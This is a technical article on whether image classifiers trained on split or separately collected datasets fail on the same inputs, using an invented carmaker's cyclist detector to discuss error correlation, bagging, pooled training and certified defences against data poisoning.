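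Here $h_1(x_m)$ is the first network's answer for image $m$, and $p_2(h_1(x_m))$ is the probability that the second network assigns to that answer. The first term applies only when the first network is wrong, and it grows as the second network gives the same wrong answer a higher probability. Suppose the first network reads a "g" as a "q". If the second gives "q" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3, but if it gives "q" only 0.1, the penalty is about 0.1. The second term does the same with the networks exchanged. The two terms therefore penalize shared errors in particular, and add little when the networks choose different wrong letters.

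A weight $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy. As the researchers raised it from 0 to 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the average accuracy dropped from over 91% to about 72%. Joint accuracy peaked at a weight of about 7.5, almost one percentage point above its starting value of 93.5%, with a correlation of about 0.5. If joint accuracy means that at least one network is right, joint failures fell from 6.5% to somewhat under 6%, a larger drop than splitting the data achieved. In the most uncertain eighth of the images, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07 on EMNIST but only from 0.33 to 0.21 on CIFAR-10.

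Stronger penalties worked less well. Some, meant to enforce opposite or independent outputs, made training uncontrollable. Another penalised the error correlation directly and produced negative correlations, but improved the networks' combined performance even less.

The results were similar with five networks on EMNIST. After ordinary training, 96% of the images were classified correctly by at least one network, and a penalty weight of 10 raised this to 97%. At a weight of 100, the mean correlation fell to 0.43, but one network stayed at 91% accuracy while the other four fell to between 39% and 73%. The share of images that at least one network classified correctly dropped to 93%, lower than with no penalty. The four weaker networks often failed on the same letters.

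Majority decisions gained nothing from the penalty. At least three of the five ordinary networks were right on 92% of the images, and a penalty weight of 10 lowered this to 90%. Five independent networks with an accuracy of 92.45%, the figure the researchers take as their reference, would manage 99.6%. (This is arithmetic. The paper's own table has 96%, which does not follow from that accuracy.)

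### Five views of the same digits

In a further experiment, each network received a different view of the same digits to simulate different sensors. The 3D-MNIST collection contains 10,000 training digits and 2,000 test digits as 3D point clouds. Gottschalk and colleagues chose five angles at random, rotated every digit by each angle and projected it onto a flat image. Each network trained on images from only one angle and was tested on images from the same angle. The five training sets therefore shared no images but showed the same digits with the same labels.

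The mean error correlation was 0.24, much lower than for any earlier pair trained without the penalty. Individual accuracies were also much lower, between 70% and 82%, although digits are normally easier to recognise than letters. With an average error rate of 25%, the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 11% for a typical pair, compared with 6.5% on EMNIST. Adding more views helped. At least one of the five networks was right on 97% of the digits, and summing their probabilities gave 89% accuracy, compared with 75% for an average single network. The penalty for shared mistakes brought no further improvement here.

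Different views can help when a digit is unreadable from one side, but they can't make up for a handwriting style missing from the collection, because all five networks trained on the same 10,000 digits.

### Half the data against all of it

Doran and Reif also split a dataset and were more hopeful about the result. They divided the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two sets of 30,000, trained identical convolutional networks on the two sets, and added the networks' output scores to get a single answer. They did this for three versions of the network that differed in numerical precision.

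On 10,000 test digits, the simplest version made 58 errors when trained on the first half of the 60,000 training digits and 44 when trained on the second. The combined pair made 43, and a single network trained on all 60,000 made 42. In the second version, the networks trained on each half made 59 and 56 errors, the pair 50, and the single network 49. In the third, the networks trained on each half made 55 and 70, the pair 43, and the single network 39. Doran and Reif thought this was a promising approach for unmodified architectures.

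The figures support the more modest conclusion that combining the two networks recovered most of what each had lost by training on half the data, but the pair never beat one network trained on all of it. Pairs trained on all 60,000 digits and differing only in precision did better, with 34 to 37 errors. The test also gives little information about joint failures, because the published figures are only the accuracies of the separate networks and of their combined answer. If both networks give their highest score to the same wrong digit, so does the sum of their scores. The simplest pair therefore made at most 43 errors of this kind, but the exact number is unknown.

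Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregation) is an older statistical method for varying the training data. Each model trains on a sample as large as the dataset, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. With $n$ images in the dataset, the chance that a particular image is never drawn is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so each model trains on about 63% of the distinct images. Any two samples share about 40% of the dataset.

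Bagging suits decision trees because the group improves even though each tree gets worse. It has had a poor record with neural networks since the mid-2010s. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) traced most of the harm to the images that each bootstrap sample leaves out. Networks trained on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the dataset, lost about as much accuracy as networks trained on bootstrap samples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) also found that bagging hurt performance, and that random starting weights and a random order of images created enough variety.

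The missing images may not fully explain the result. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct images in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* and still found that bootstrapping had no benefit over simpler methods. Bagged networks also did worse in every experiment in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024). *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examined roughly 600 groups of networks and found that discouraging differences between members did not harm groups of large networks and sometimes helped them.

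These studies mostly evaluate a group of models by its combined answer, whereas a safety engineer may care more about how often all the models are wrong at once. A method can do badly on the first measure and well on the second, but the EMNIST and CIFAR-10 results give no reason to expect this from splitting a dataset.

The measurements of error correlation date from 2021 and come from small networks and tiny images, so they are a weak guide to the size of the effect in a current detector. Developers now often start from a network already trained on a very large general collection of images. If the carmaker starts both detectors from the same network, the detectors share most of their training images, however it divides the last 100,000.

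### How often two such networks agree

*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) reports that, on many different tasks, two classifiers trained in the same way on random disjoint subsets of a dataset agree with each other about as often as each agrees with the correct label. For example, if both classifiers are right on half the images of a ten-class problem, they give the same answer on about half the images. They would agree much less often if each made its own random errors, and much more often if their errors were strongly correlated.

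The researchers call this the agreement property. It held approximately for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. It also held approximately for decision trees on 92 small classification tasks and for kernel methods, which classify each input by comparing it with the training examples. The size of the training subsets made little difference, and the property held for both weak and good classifiers.

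It has a direct consequence for redundancy, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let each network have error rate $e$. Write $b$ for the probability that both are wrong and $s$ for the probability that both give the same wrong answer. Both are right with probability $1-2e+b$, so they agree with probability $1-2e+b+s$. The agreement property sets this equal to the accuracy, $1-e$, and therefore

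$$b+s=e$$

Agreed errors are a subset of joint failures, so $s$ is at most $b$, and $b$ is at least $e/2$. When two networks are trained on disjoint halves, at least half of each network's errors are therefore on inputs that the other also gets wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the joint failure rate is at least five times what it would be if errors were independent, and at 1% it is at least 50 times. For accurate networks, the error correlation cannot be much below 0.5.

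With only two classes, such as "cyclist" and "no cyclist", two networks that are both wrong always give the same answer. Then $s=b=e/2$, and comparing the outputs catches exactly half of each network's errors. With more classes, the comparison misses only the errors where both networks give the same wrong answer. These are at most half of each network's errors, so the comparison catches at least half. For the invented networks trained on separate samples from the carmaker's source, comparison with the second network caught 54% of the first one's errors.

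For the split pairs, the joint failure rates calculated from Gottschalk and colleagues' figures are above the lower bound of half the error rate. The joint failure rate is 6.5% on EMNIST, where the bound is 5.2%, and 26% on CIFAR-10, where the bound is 17%. This is weaker support than it appears, because those networks may not satisfy the conditions for the agreement property.

Nakkiran and Bansal state it as a conjecture for interpolating classifiers, which fit every training example without error. Developers often stop training before that point or constrain the network in other ways. The conjecture also requires both classifiers to be of the same type and trained on separate samples from one source. Even then, nobody knows exactly which classifiers and datasets qualify, and some of the kernel experiments deviated from the prediction. The only proof covers the nearest-neighbour method,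 which copies the label of the most similar training example, and it needs further assumptions.

The agreement property also holds only on average, so an engineer cannot use how often different networks agree on a single image to estimate the chance of an error on it. The property would hold exactly if every image were either easy, so that every network got it right, or hard, so that every network guessed at random. Nakkiran and Bansal tested this explanation and found that the images in their experiments did not divide neatly into these two groups.

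When the data has a gap, the most important condition is that the test images come from the same source as the training images. On other images, disagreement between the models becomes a less reliable estimate of their error. The carmaker could run its two detectors on unlabelled afternoon footage and use their rate of disagreement to estimate their error rate. At night, both detectors might report an empty road nearly every time, and the estimated error rate would be close to zero even if they were often wrong. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless lists agreement between models among the ways to predict accuracy on unlabelled images from a changed source. Anyone using this method for safety would need labelled night images to check that it works at night.

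### Random and consistent labelling mistakes

In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, labelled a random 30% of the cats "object", and trained a network until it fitted every label. On new photographs, the network labelled roughly 30% of the cats "object" but mislabelled few of the other animals, although the training labels had not identified which animals were cats.

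Preliminary tests suggest that if many networks each train on a fresh sample with 20% of the dogs labelled as cats, about 20% of the networks will call the dog in a given photograph a cat. Two networks trained this way with 30% wrong labels would then both mislabel the same cat about 9% of the time, and a vote among many networks would nearly always give the right answer. Separate data can thus help a great deal with random labelling mistakes, but in some of these experiments, networks trained on the same data from different random starts did about as well.

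The benefit disappears when wrong labels outnumber right ones for a particular kind of image. If annotators marked 60% of the dimly lit cyclists as empty road, about 60% of the networks will label such cyclists as empty road and outvote the rest.

### One corrupted image, one model

Splitting does provide one guarantee, against an attacker who tampers with a limited number of training examples. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide a dataset into many parts, train one network on each and let the networks vote. The guarantee relies on a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an image into a number, to assign each image to a part. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. The assignment depends only on the image itself, so an attacker cannot move an image to another part by adding or removing other images.

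Since each image belongs to one part, adding or removing an image can change only one network and so only one vote. This holds only if training is repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix each network's random seed in advance. They use a different seed for each network, which they found makes the outputs less correlated.

Suppose the carmaker trains 51 detectors in this way, and for some image 39 vote "cyclist" and 12 vote "empty road". An attacker does the most damage by turning "cyclist" votes into "empty road" votes, because each one narrows the lead by two. The number of changed votes that the result is sure to survive is half the lead, rounded down:

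$$\left\lfloor\frac{39-12}{2}\right\rfloor=13$$

After 13 changed votes, "cyclist" still wins 26 to 25, but a fourteenth would reverse the result. The answer for this image is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker inserts or removes up to 13 training images, whatever they contain. The method breaks ties using a fixed order of the classes, which can lower this number by one in other cases but not in this one. Altering an image counts as a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part of the dataset, so the guarantee covers only six altered images.

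The guarantee also covers the attack with the reflective patch. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it extends to hidden patterns that an attacker places on test images, provided that the patterns have no effect without poisoned training data. If the attacker has added ten training images of patched cyclists labelled as empty road, at most ten of the 51 votes can change.

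Levine and Feizi computed the guarantee for every test image in three datasets. At least half of the MNIST digits were safe against more than 500 inserted or removed training images. The figure was 20 for German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10. An answer that withstands 500 changes needs a lead of at least 1,000 votes, and therefore at least 1,000 networks, each trained on an average of at most 60 of the 60,000 digits. Networks can learn digits from so few examples, but probably not road scenes.

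If the attacker can change only labels, each network can safely train on all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part. With this method, at least half of the MNIST digits tolerated over 600 changed labels, about 1% of the total, and the CIFAR-10 figure rose to over 300. But the networks no longer train on separate images, so a gap in the dataset directly affects all of them.

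*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the guarantee by using each part to train several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is right and the networks learn as much as possible from little data.

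Two papers extended the method further in 2026. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses knowledge of the networks' internals to calculate the most damage that changed labels can do, whereas the original calculation treats every affected vote as lost. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* applies voting between models trained on disjoint parts of the data to generated text. It also calculates how many answers in a set are guaranteed to stay correct when the attacker can make a fixed total number of changes. All of these results concern deliberate corruption of limited size.

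The guarantee is only that the vote will not change, so it protects wrong votes as well as right ones. If the carmaker's source contains no cyclists at night, all 51 parts lack them, and 39 votes for "empty road" are as safe from tampering as 39 votes for "cyclist". The guarantee also doesn't cover a consistent labelling mistake, because too many images carry it. If 1% of the 100,000 images do, each part contains about 20 of them, and every network may be affected.

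Dividing the dataset can make detection of rare scenes worse. Suppose the dataset contains 20 images of cyclists at night. Each goes to one of the 51 parts, so at least 31 detectors train without any. On average about 34 do, and the others usually get just one. A single detector trained on the whole dataset would have had all 20. Using more parts lets the vote tolerate more corrupted images, but a smaller share of the detectors then train on any examples of the rare scene.

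Dividing the data differently would protect against larger faults. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to data whose items are connected, and finds that the argument requires only that the parts be independent of one another. The carmaker could therefore divide its images by annotator. With 51 annotators and one detector for each, the outcome of a 39 to 12 vote would stay the same even if 13 annotators had mislabelled all their images, but not if all 51 had followed the same misleading instruction sheet.

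## Training on separately collected datasets

Both halves of the carmaker's dataset come from the same roads, cameras and annotator instructions, no matter how it is split. A separate data source can change all of these. A detector trained on street-camera images will also have gaps, but for different reasons than the afternoon drivers' detector, and in theory the covariance between their difficulties could even be negative. The experiments that come closest to testing this changed something else along with the source, so working out how much the data contributed takes some care.

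### Pressure and temperature in a ship's engine

Partridge and Sharkey (1994), in *Neural computing for software reliability*, proposed using neural networks as the versions in N-version programming, hoping that networks trained differently would not share faults.

In *Combining diverse neural nets*, Sharkey and Sharkey (1997) compared several ways of making networks differ. The networks used simulated readings from a ship's diesel engine to classify its fuel injection as early, late or correct. Some used the pressure inside the cylinder, some the temperature, and some both. For each kind of reading, the researchers trained networks on nine non-overlapping sets of 150 examples, starting from nine different sets of random weights.

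On 314 test examples, networks trained on the same pressure data from different starting weights had error correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. With separate sets of pressure data, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. When the networks used different kinds of readings, three quarters of the correlations were within 0.05 of zero. The highest correlation between a pressure network and a temperature network was 0.40.

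The theory of joint failure predicts this order, but the sources in this experiment were different sensors. The networks therefore received different inputs in use as well as in training, so they are more like a camera and a radar than two camera detectors trained in different cities.

The test also had only 314 examples, so a network with the average accuracy of about 98% makes only five or six errors. If two networks make five errors each, their correlation is −0.02 if they share no errors and 0.19 if they share one. A correlation near zero therefore shows little more than that a few errors didn't overlap.

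Sharkey and Sharkey then picked three networks with different kinds of readings that shared no errors on the 314 examples. A majority vote of the three was right on all 100 examples in a second test. However, a single network of average accuracy would get all 100 right nearly one time in five. The researchers also got perfect votes on both tests from three networks trained on one set of pressure data, after distorting the readings in a different way for two of them. The perfect scores are therefore no evidence that the networks needed different sources.

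Partridge and Yates (1997), in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, used a single database of 20,000 distorted letters in 20 printed fonts. They trained 132 networks under varying conditions and picked sets of nine with diverse errors, a method they had developed in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1996). In the set they chose for the fewest shared failures, at least five of the nine networks were right on 85.9% of the 4,000 test letters, compared with 88.6% for the best single network.

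Accepting whichever letter got the most votes instead raised accuracy to 91.1%. On the additional 5% of letters, at most four networks were right, but the wrong votes were split among different letters, so the correct letter still won. A detector that only decides between "cyclist" and "no cyclist" can't benefit from split votes, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

### Eighty-two image classifiers

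Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image classifiers, including some trained on very large collections of images from outside the usual benchmarks. They tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their reference model was ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained on ImageNet's own labelled photographs. They paired it with models whose training differed from its own to an increasing degree:

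- only the random starting weights
- settings such as the learning rate
- the architecture
- the training objective
- the dataset

The differences accumulate along this list. A model trained on another dataset usually has another architecture and other settings too.

A training objective is what a network is trained to do, such as predict the label a person assigned to an image (supervised training) or recognise which items belong together (contrastive training). Among contrastive networks, SimCLR learns to match two altered copies of the same photograph, while CLIP and ALIGN learn to match images with their captions. CLIP and ALIGN can then classify a photograph "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing it with the written class names.

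The researchers measured error inconsistency, the share of test images on which exactly one of the two models is right. If the models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $I$ is their error inconsistency, then

$$P(\text{both wrong})=\frac{e_1+e_2-I}{2}$$

When two models' accuracies are fixed, higher error inconsistency means that both fail on fewer examples. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues restricted their main comparison to models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy would have little influence. They combined each pair by adjusting each model's confidence to match its actual accuracy and then averaging the outputs.

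The table shows seven of these pairs. The joint failure rates and error correlations are calculated here from the published figures, with an accuracy of 76.2% for ResNet-50. (The paper gives both 76.2% and 76.5%.)

| Model paired with ResNet-50 | What differed, besides settings | Accuracy (%) | Exactly one right (%) | Both wrong (%, calculated) | Error correlation (calculated) | Combined accuracy (%) |
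|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained | Random start | 76.2 | 8.5 | 20 | 0.77 | 77.3 |
| TF-Inception-V3 | Architecture | 77.9 | 12.6 | 17 | 0.65 | 79.7 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6 | 12.8 | 18 | 0.65 | 78.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, dataset | 77.9 | 12.5 | 17 | 0.65 | 79.7 |
| CLIP-S | Architecture, objective, dataset | 75.7 | 16.9 | 16 | 0.54 | 80.4 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Architecture, objective, dataset, no ImageNet labels | 76.6 | 21.4 | 13 | 0.41 | 83.2 |
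| ALIGN, zero-shot | Architecture, objective, dataset, no ImageNet labels | 75.5 | 23.0 | 13 | 0.37 | 83.4 |

Combined, ResNet-50 and ALIGN reached 83.4% accuracy, about seven percentage points more than either alone. Both were wrong on about 13% of the photographs, a third lower than the rate for ResNet-50 and its retrained copy. If their errors were independent, the rate would have been 6%, so even the most different pair failed together about twice as often as expected by chance.

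Error inconsistency is a poor measure of redundancy when two models differ in accuracy. CLIP-S used zero-shot is right on only 63% of the photographs, and its error inconsistency with ResNet-50 is 27%, higher than for any pair in the table. But both models are wrong on 17% of the photographs, at least as many as ResNet-50 and TF-Inception-V3 both get wrong. The high inconsistency comes mostly from errors that only CLIP-S makes. A related measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals the error correlation when two models have the same error rate. *LAION-C* (2025) uses error consistency to compare the mistakes of vision models with those of people.

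Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that CLIP-S did better on photographs of man-made things and ResNet-50 on photographs of nature. Two models that differed only in architecture also had different strengths, but these did not follow groups of classes. Asymmetric redundancy requires specialisation by subject, which makes one model reliable on a whole category where the other is weak.

### What else changed along with the data

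In most of these pairs, the effect of the dataset cannot be separated from that of the objective. Of the 12 models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues placed in the dataset category, only four fell within the main accuracy range, and three of those were contrastive. The fourth, ViT-S/16, was trained with supervision on ImageNet-21k. It has the same accuracy as TF-Inception-V3, which was trained on ordinary ImageNet, and both models' errors overlap with ResNet-50's to almost exactly the same extent.

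This comparison suggests that changing both the dataset and the architecture had no more effect than changing the architecture alone. But the new dataset, ImageNet-21k, is a larger collection from the same project as ordinary ImageNet, so it is hardly a separate source.

BiT-1k is a better comparison, although it falls outside the accuracy range. Google trained it on JFT, an internal collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Its accuracy is 82.9%, and the published figures imply an error correlation with ResNet-50 of about 0.53. The correlation is about 0.67 for EfficientNet-B3, which has an accuracy of 80.9% and was trained only on ImageNet. Both models are supervised, so the gap suggests that the data source itself matters, but it doesn't establish this because the models also differ in architecture and accuracy.

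The way a model produces its answer also affects the correlation. When the researchers gave ALIGN a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, its accuracy rose to 84.7% and its calculated correlation with ResNet-50 rose from 0.37 to 0.49. Some of the original difference between the two models may therefore have arisen because ALIGN had never learned ImageNet's labels, not because of its training images.

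The specialisation results favour the training data as an explanation. CLIP-S and SimCLR are both contrastive, yet they show a similar split between man-made things and nature. SimCLR learned from ImageNet's photographs, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP's different training images have a large effect. However, the two models also differ in architecture, and only CLIP learned from captions.

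A clean test would hold constant the architecture, the objective, the number of images, the length of training, the list of classes and the method of producing an answer. The experimenter would train several networks on separate samples from source A and several on separate samples from source B. Comparing the joint failure rate of pairs with one network from each source to the average of the rates for A pairs and B pairs would show the effect of changing the source.

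*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses part of this design in a comparison of seven CLIP models that share an architecture and an objective but were trained on different web-scale datasets. Some of these datasets are related, such as LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The study compares the models' representations (the lists of numbers a network uses internally to describe an image), not their errors.

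Similar representations don't reliably indicate shared errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a standard measure of similarity between representations was not well correlated with error consistency across several pairs of models. This limits what other recent studies of representations can show about shared errors. *MOSAIC* (2026) found that pathology models with the same training objective had more similar representations than models with the same type of architecture. That makes it more plausible that the objective explains part of the difference between ResNet-50 and ALIGN, but it doesn't show how much.

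Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, asked whether models diverge predictably on particular images. For each image, they found the 50 most similar training images according to one model and counted how many of them were also among the most similar according to other models. A small network could partly predict this overlap from a single model's representation, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 between predicted and actual values. Disagreement between models thus depends systematically on the image, but the models differed in data, objective and architecture at once, so the disagreement can't be attributed to data alone.

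### Why higher accuracy may not help the night cyclist

Even if the data alone had caused the seven-point gain on ImageNet, it would not show that the second model corrected the errors that matter for safety. Accuracy counts every image equally, so a pair of detectors could gain seven points on ordinary road scenes and still miss every cyclist riding at night.

Some of the gain from combining models would occur even if they were trained on the same data. ResNet-50 gained about one point when combined with a retrained copy of itself, because averaging cancels some of the errors that depend on the random initialization. Training-induced errors recur whatever the initialization, so averaging retrained copies doesn't remove them.

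Averaging can also discard a correct answer. At least one of ResNet-50 and ALIGN was right on about 87% of the photographs, but their combined answer was right on only 83.4%, so averaging discarded a correct answer on about 4% of them. The same could happen at night if the street-camera detector gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.6 and the carmaker's detector gives it 0.05. The average would be about 0.33, and the system would report an empty road.

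To find out whether a second data source catches systematic errors, the carmaker could train its first detector several times on the same data, collect the test images it gets wrong every time, and count how many of these the second detector gets right. This would leave out errors a new random start could have fixed. Sorting the remaining images by condition would show whether the second detector catches the night cyclists that the first one misses. The test images would have to cover the full range of driving conditions.

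### Driving data from elsewhere

A common way to compare driving datasets is to train a detector on one and test it on another. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) cites such a study by Sanchez and colleagues on LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. LiDAR detectors trained on a single dataset generalised poorly. Training on several datasets improved generalisation by more than 10% and gave 5.3% better accuracy than training on any individual dataset.

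If a detector does well on its own source and badly on another, detectors evidently learn different things from the two sources, which is encouraging for asymmetric redundancy. But driving datasets rarely differ only in location. According to Zhou and colleagues, nuScenes uses six cameras and one LiDAR sensor, while Argoverse 2 uses nine cameras and two LiDAR sensors. A detector may therefore fail on another company's data because of unfamiliar sensors rather than unfamiliar roads.

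In a redundant system, both detectors have to work in the same car. Street cameras point down from poles, while the carmaker's camera points ahead from behind the windscreen, so a detector trained on street-camera images may do badly in the car even by day. Suppose it is wrong on 5% of the car's inputs and the carmaker's own detector is wrong on 1%. Then exactly one of them is wrong on at least 4% of inputs, and the street-camera detector is the wrong one in at least five out of six of these cases. A system that brakes at every disagreement would therefore brake mostly because of the street-camera detector's mistakes.

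To measure how often two detectors fail together, an experimenter has to run both on the same scenes and record which detectors missed each cyclist. Scores from cross-dataset tests can't provide this measurement, because two detectors that each miss 10% of cyclists may miss the same ones or entirely different ones.

### One model trained on all the data

The carmaker could pool the images from both sources and train one detector instead of two. This detector could learn about cyclists at night from the street cameras and about motorways from the drivers. It would also need only half as much computing in the car.

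The results from Sanchez and colleagues favour pooling, at least over a single detector trained on one dataset. The ImageNet results allow a rough comparison between one model that uses both data sources and a pair of models. ALIGN with a final layer trained on ImageNet reached 84.7% accuracy, while ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN together reached 83.4%. For CLIP-L, the corresponding figures were 85.0% and 83.2%.

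The pair still has an advantage when only one of the two models needs to be right. ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN were wrong on the same photographs about 13% of the time, while the single ALIGN model was wrong about 15% of the time. Adding ResNet-50 to the single model also raised its accuracy slightly, to 85.5%.

However, a carmaker that can run two detectors could also train both on the pooled data. In the earlier invented example, each network was wrong on 0.1% of inputs outside its source's gap, and two networks from different sources failed together on about 0.002% of inputs when the gaps were separate. If pooling filled both gaps completely, two networks trained on all the data would each be wrong on 0.1% of all inputs. If their remaining errors depended only on the random start, they would fail together on 0.0001% of inputs, about a twentieth as often as the separately trained pair.

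The pooled pair would also cause fewer false alarms, because exactly one network would be wrong on about 0.2% of inputs, compared with 2.2% for the separately trained pair. Pooling is therefore the better use of the data when the main problem is that each dataset lacks something the other has, provided that the combined dataset contains enough examples of the rare scenes.

Pooling does worse than separate training when one dataset contains a consistent error. Suppose the street-camera annotators label every cyclist waiting at a red light as a pedestrian. The carmaker's annotators label them correctly, but the street cameras supply far more of these cyclists, so the wrong label dominates the pooled dataset and both pooled networks learn the mistake. A network trained only on the carmaker's data still recognises these cyclists. In the invented example, the pooled pair loses its advantage once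 the mistake affects more than about 0.002% of inputs, or one in 50,000. The same argument applies if an attacker corrupts one source.

As a compromise, the carmaker could train one network on the pooled data and the other only on the drivers' images. With the same invented numbers, this pair fails together on about 0.001% of inputs, half the rate of the separately trained pair. The drivers' network would catch most errors caused by the street-camera labels, but both networks would learn any mistakes in the drivers' labels. The carmaker should therefore train the single-source network on whichever source has the more trustworthy labels.

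## Errors that survive a change of dataset

Even if the carmaker trains its second detector on images from another source, the two detectors will still miss some of the same cyclists. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many shared errors different training corrects. Guo took 66 image classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and collected the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 got wrong. Two groups of people had separately relabelled the validation images, and both confirmed that 444 of the 5,735 showed only the object named in the original label.

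On those 444 images, 36 other models reached 44% accuracy. Of these models, 22 had learned to match images with text, and 14 had trained on up to billions of images before learning ImageNet's classes. The original 66 classifiers could average at most 24%, because no more than 16 of them were right on any one image. The different training therefore corrected many of the shared errors, but the models were still wrong more than half the time. The 36 models differed from the original 66 in training objective as well as data, so the data may explain only part of the improvement.

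### Photographs that nearly every model gets wrong

Image classifiers tend to fail on the same photographs. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained variants of ResNet-18 and changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the order of the images. One comparison used two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet. Error consistency, a chance-corrected measure of shared errors, was around 0.7 whatever they changed.

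Thirteen of these networks all classified the same 48.2% of the validation images correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly. If every image had been equally hard and the networks had erred independently, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% of the images and all 13 wrong on almost none.

The researchers then compared 11 published models chosen for being radically different, including CLIP and a network with recurrent connections. At least ten of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, which the researchers called trivial, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%, which they called impossible. In the theory of joint failure, this means that most values of the difficulty function are near zero or one, which leaves a second model little to correct.

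When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, the overlap in errors fell almost to chance level for many pairs of models. Part of that drop comes from the selection itself, because removing images on which the models agree raises the share of disagreements. People could also tell the two kinds of image apart. Shown one of each, nine observers picked the one that was harder for networks 81% of the time.

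### Cases that are rare everywhere

The carmaker's dataset lacks night cyclists because its drivers worked in the afternoon, and a source with other working hours can fill that gap. Some scenes are rare wherever anybody films, such as a cyclist carrying a mattress. If such a scene turns up in one image in a million and each source supplies 100,000 independent images, the chance that neither dataset contains a single example is

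$$(1-10^{-6})^{200{,}000}\approx0.82$$

Even ten million images would contain only about ten examples.

Meding and colleagues' results suggest that unusual images cause shared errors. Eight observers judged how odd the presentation of the objects was in 300 ImageNet photographs, for example in position or viewpoint. The models averaged 61% accuracy on images with a normal presentation and 34% on very odd ones. The study did not count how often similar images appeared in the training data, so the odd ones may also be hard for reasons other than rarity.

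Developers can stage rare scenes or search for them. A team that stages 200 images of cyclists with mattresses gets as many examples as it would expect to find in 200 million ordinary images. The two detectors should each get their own staged scenes, because if both train on the same actor, mattress and test track, both may learn to recognise the track.

### Shared labelling rules and wrong labels

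Two teams of annotators can make the same mistakes if they work from the same rules. If both teams follow a public guide that counts anyone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, the detectors trained on their labels will learn this rule and predict walking speed for a person who is about to get on and ride across the road. If the test labels follow the same guide, the test will count the shared answer as correct.

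Wrong labels in a test set can also create apparent joint failures, because models that all name the object correctly are all marked wrong. Guo found that this is common among the 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on which all 66 classifiers failed. One of the relabellings was conclusive for 1,833 of these images, and 61% of them had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects that have ImageNet classes, so a model might have named one of the others. Only 204 images, about 11%, showed a single, correctly labelled object.

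A good part of the images that Meding and colleagues called impossible may have been impossible only because their labels were wrong. In one of Guo's tests, four models failed on 10.8% of the images, close to the share that Meding and colleagues called impossible, and 41% of the images they failed on had wrong labels. Meding and colleagues had thought that label errors played only a minor part in their results, but they used software to identify those errors. Guo's study is a preprint by a single author, but in the second relabelling, 69% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed had wrong labels.

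The opposite distortion is more dangerous. It occurs when two classifiers repeat a wrong test label and the test records their shared error as two correct answers. When an ImageNet label was wrong, a typical classifier in Guo's comparison still gave that label about 47% of the time. It may have learned the mistake from training images that people mislabelled in the same way, or the object may look like something else.

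The carmaker could look for such mistakes by having both annotation teams label the same 1,000 images before training, each under its own instructions. A third group would then check the images on which the teams disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. The carmaker should also relabel every test image that both detectors got wrong before counting joint failures.

### Labels from the same teacher

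Because labelling by hand is slow, a developer may use an existing model, called the teacher, to label the training images for new models. The label $y_i$ in the training formula then becomes $T(x_i)$, the teacher's output for image $i$. Two detectors trained on entirely different images can still learn to reproduce the same $T$. If the teacher mistakes unlit cyclists without reflective clothing for empty road, it mislabels them in both datasets, and both detectors learn the same error. Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with mislabelled cats suggests that networks can copy such a pattern precisely.

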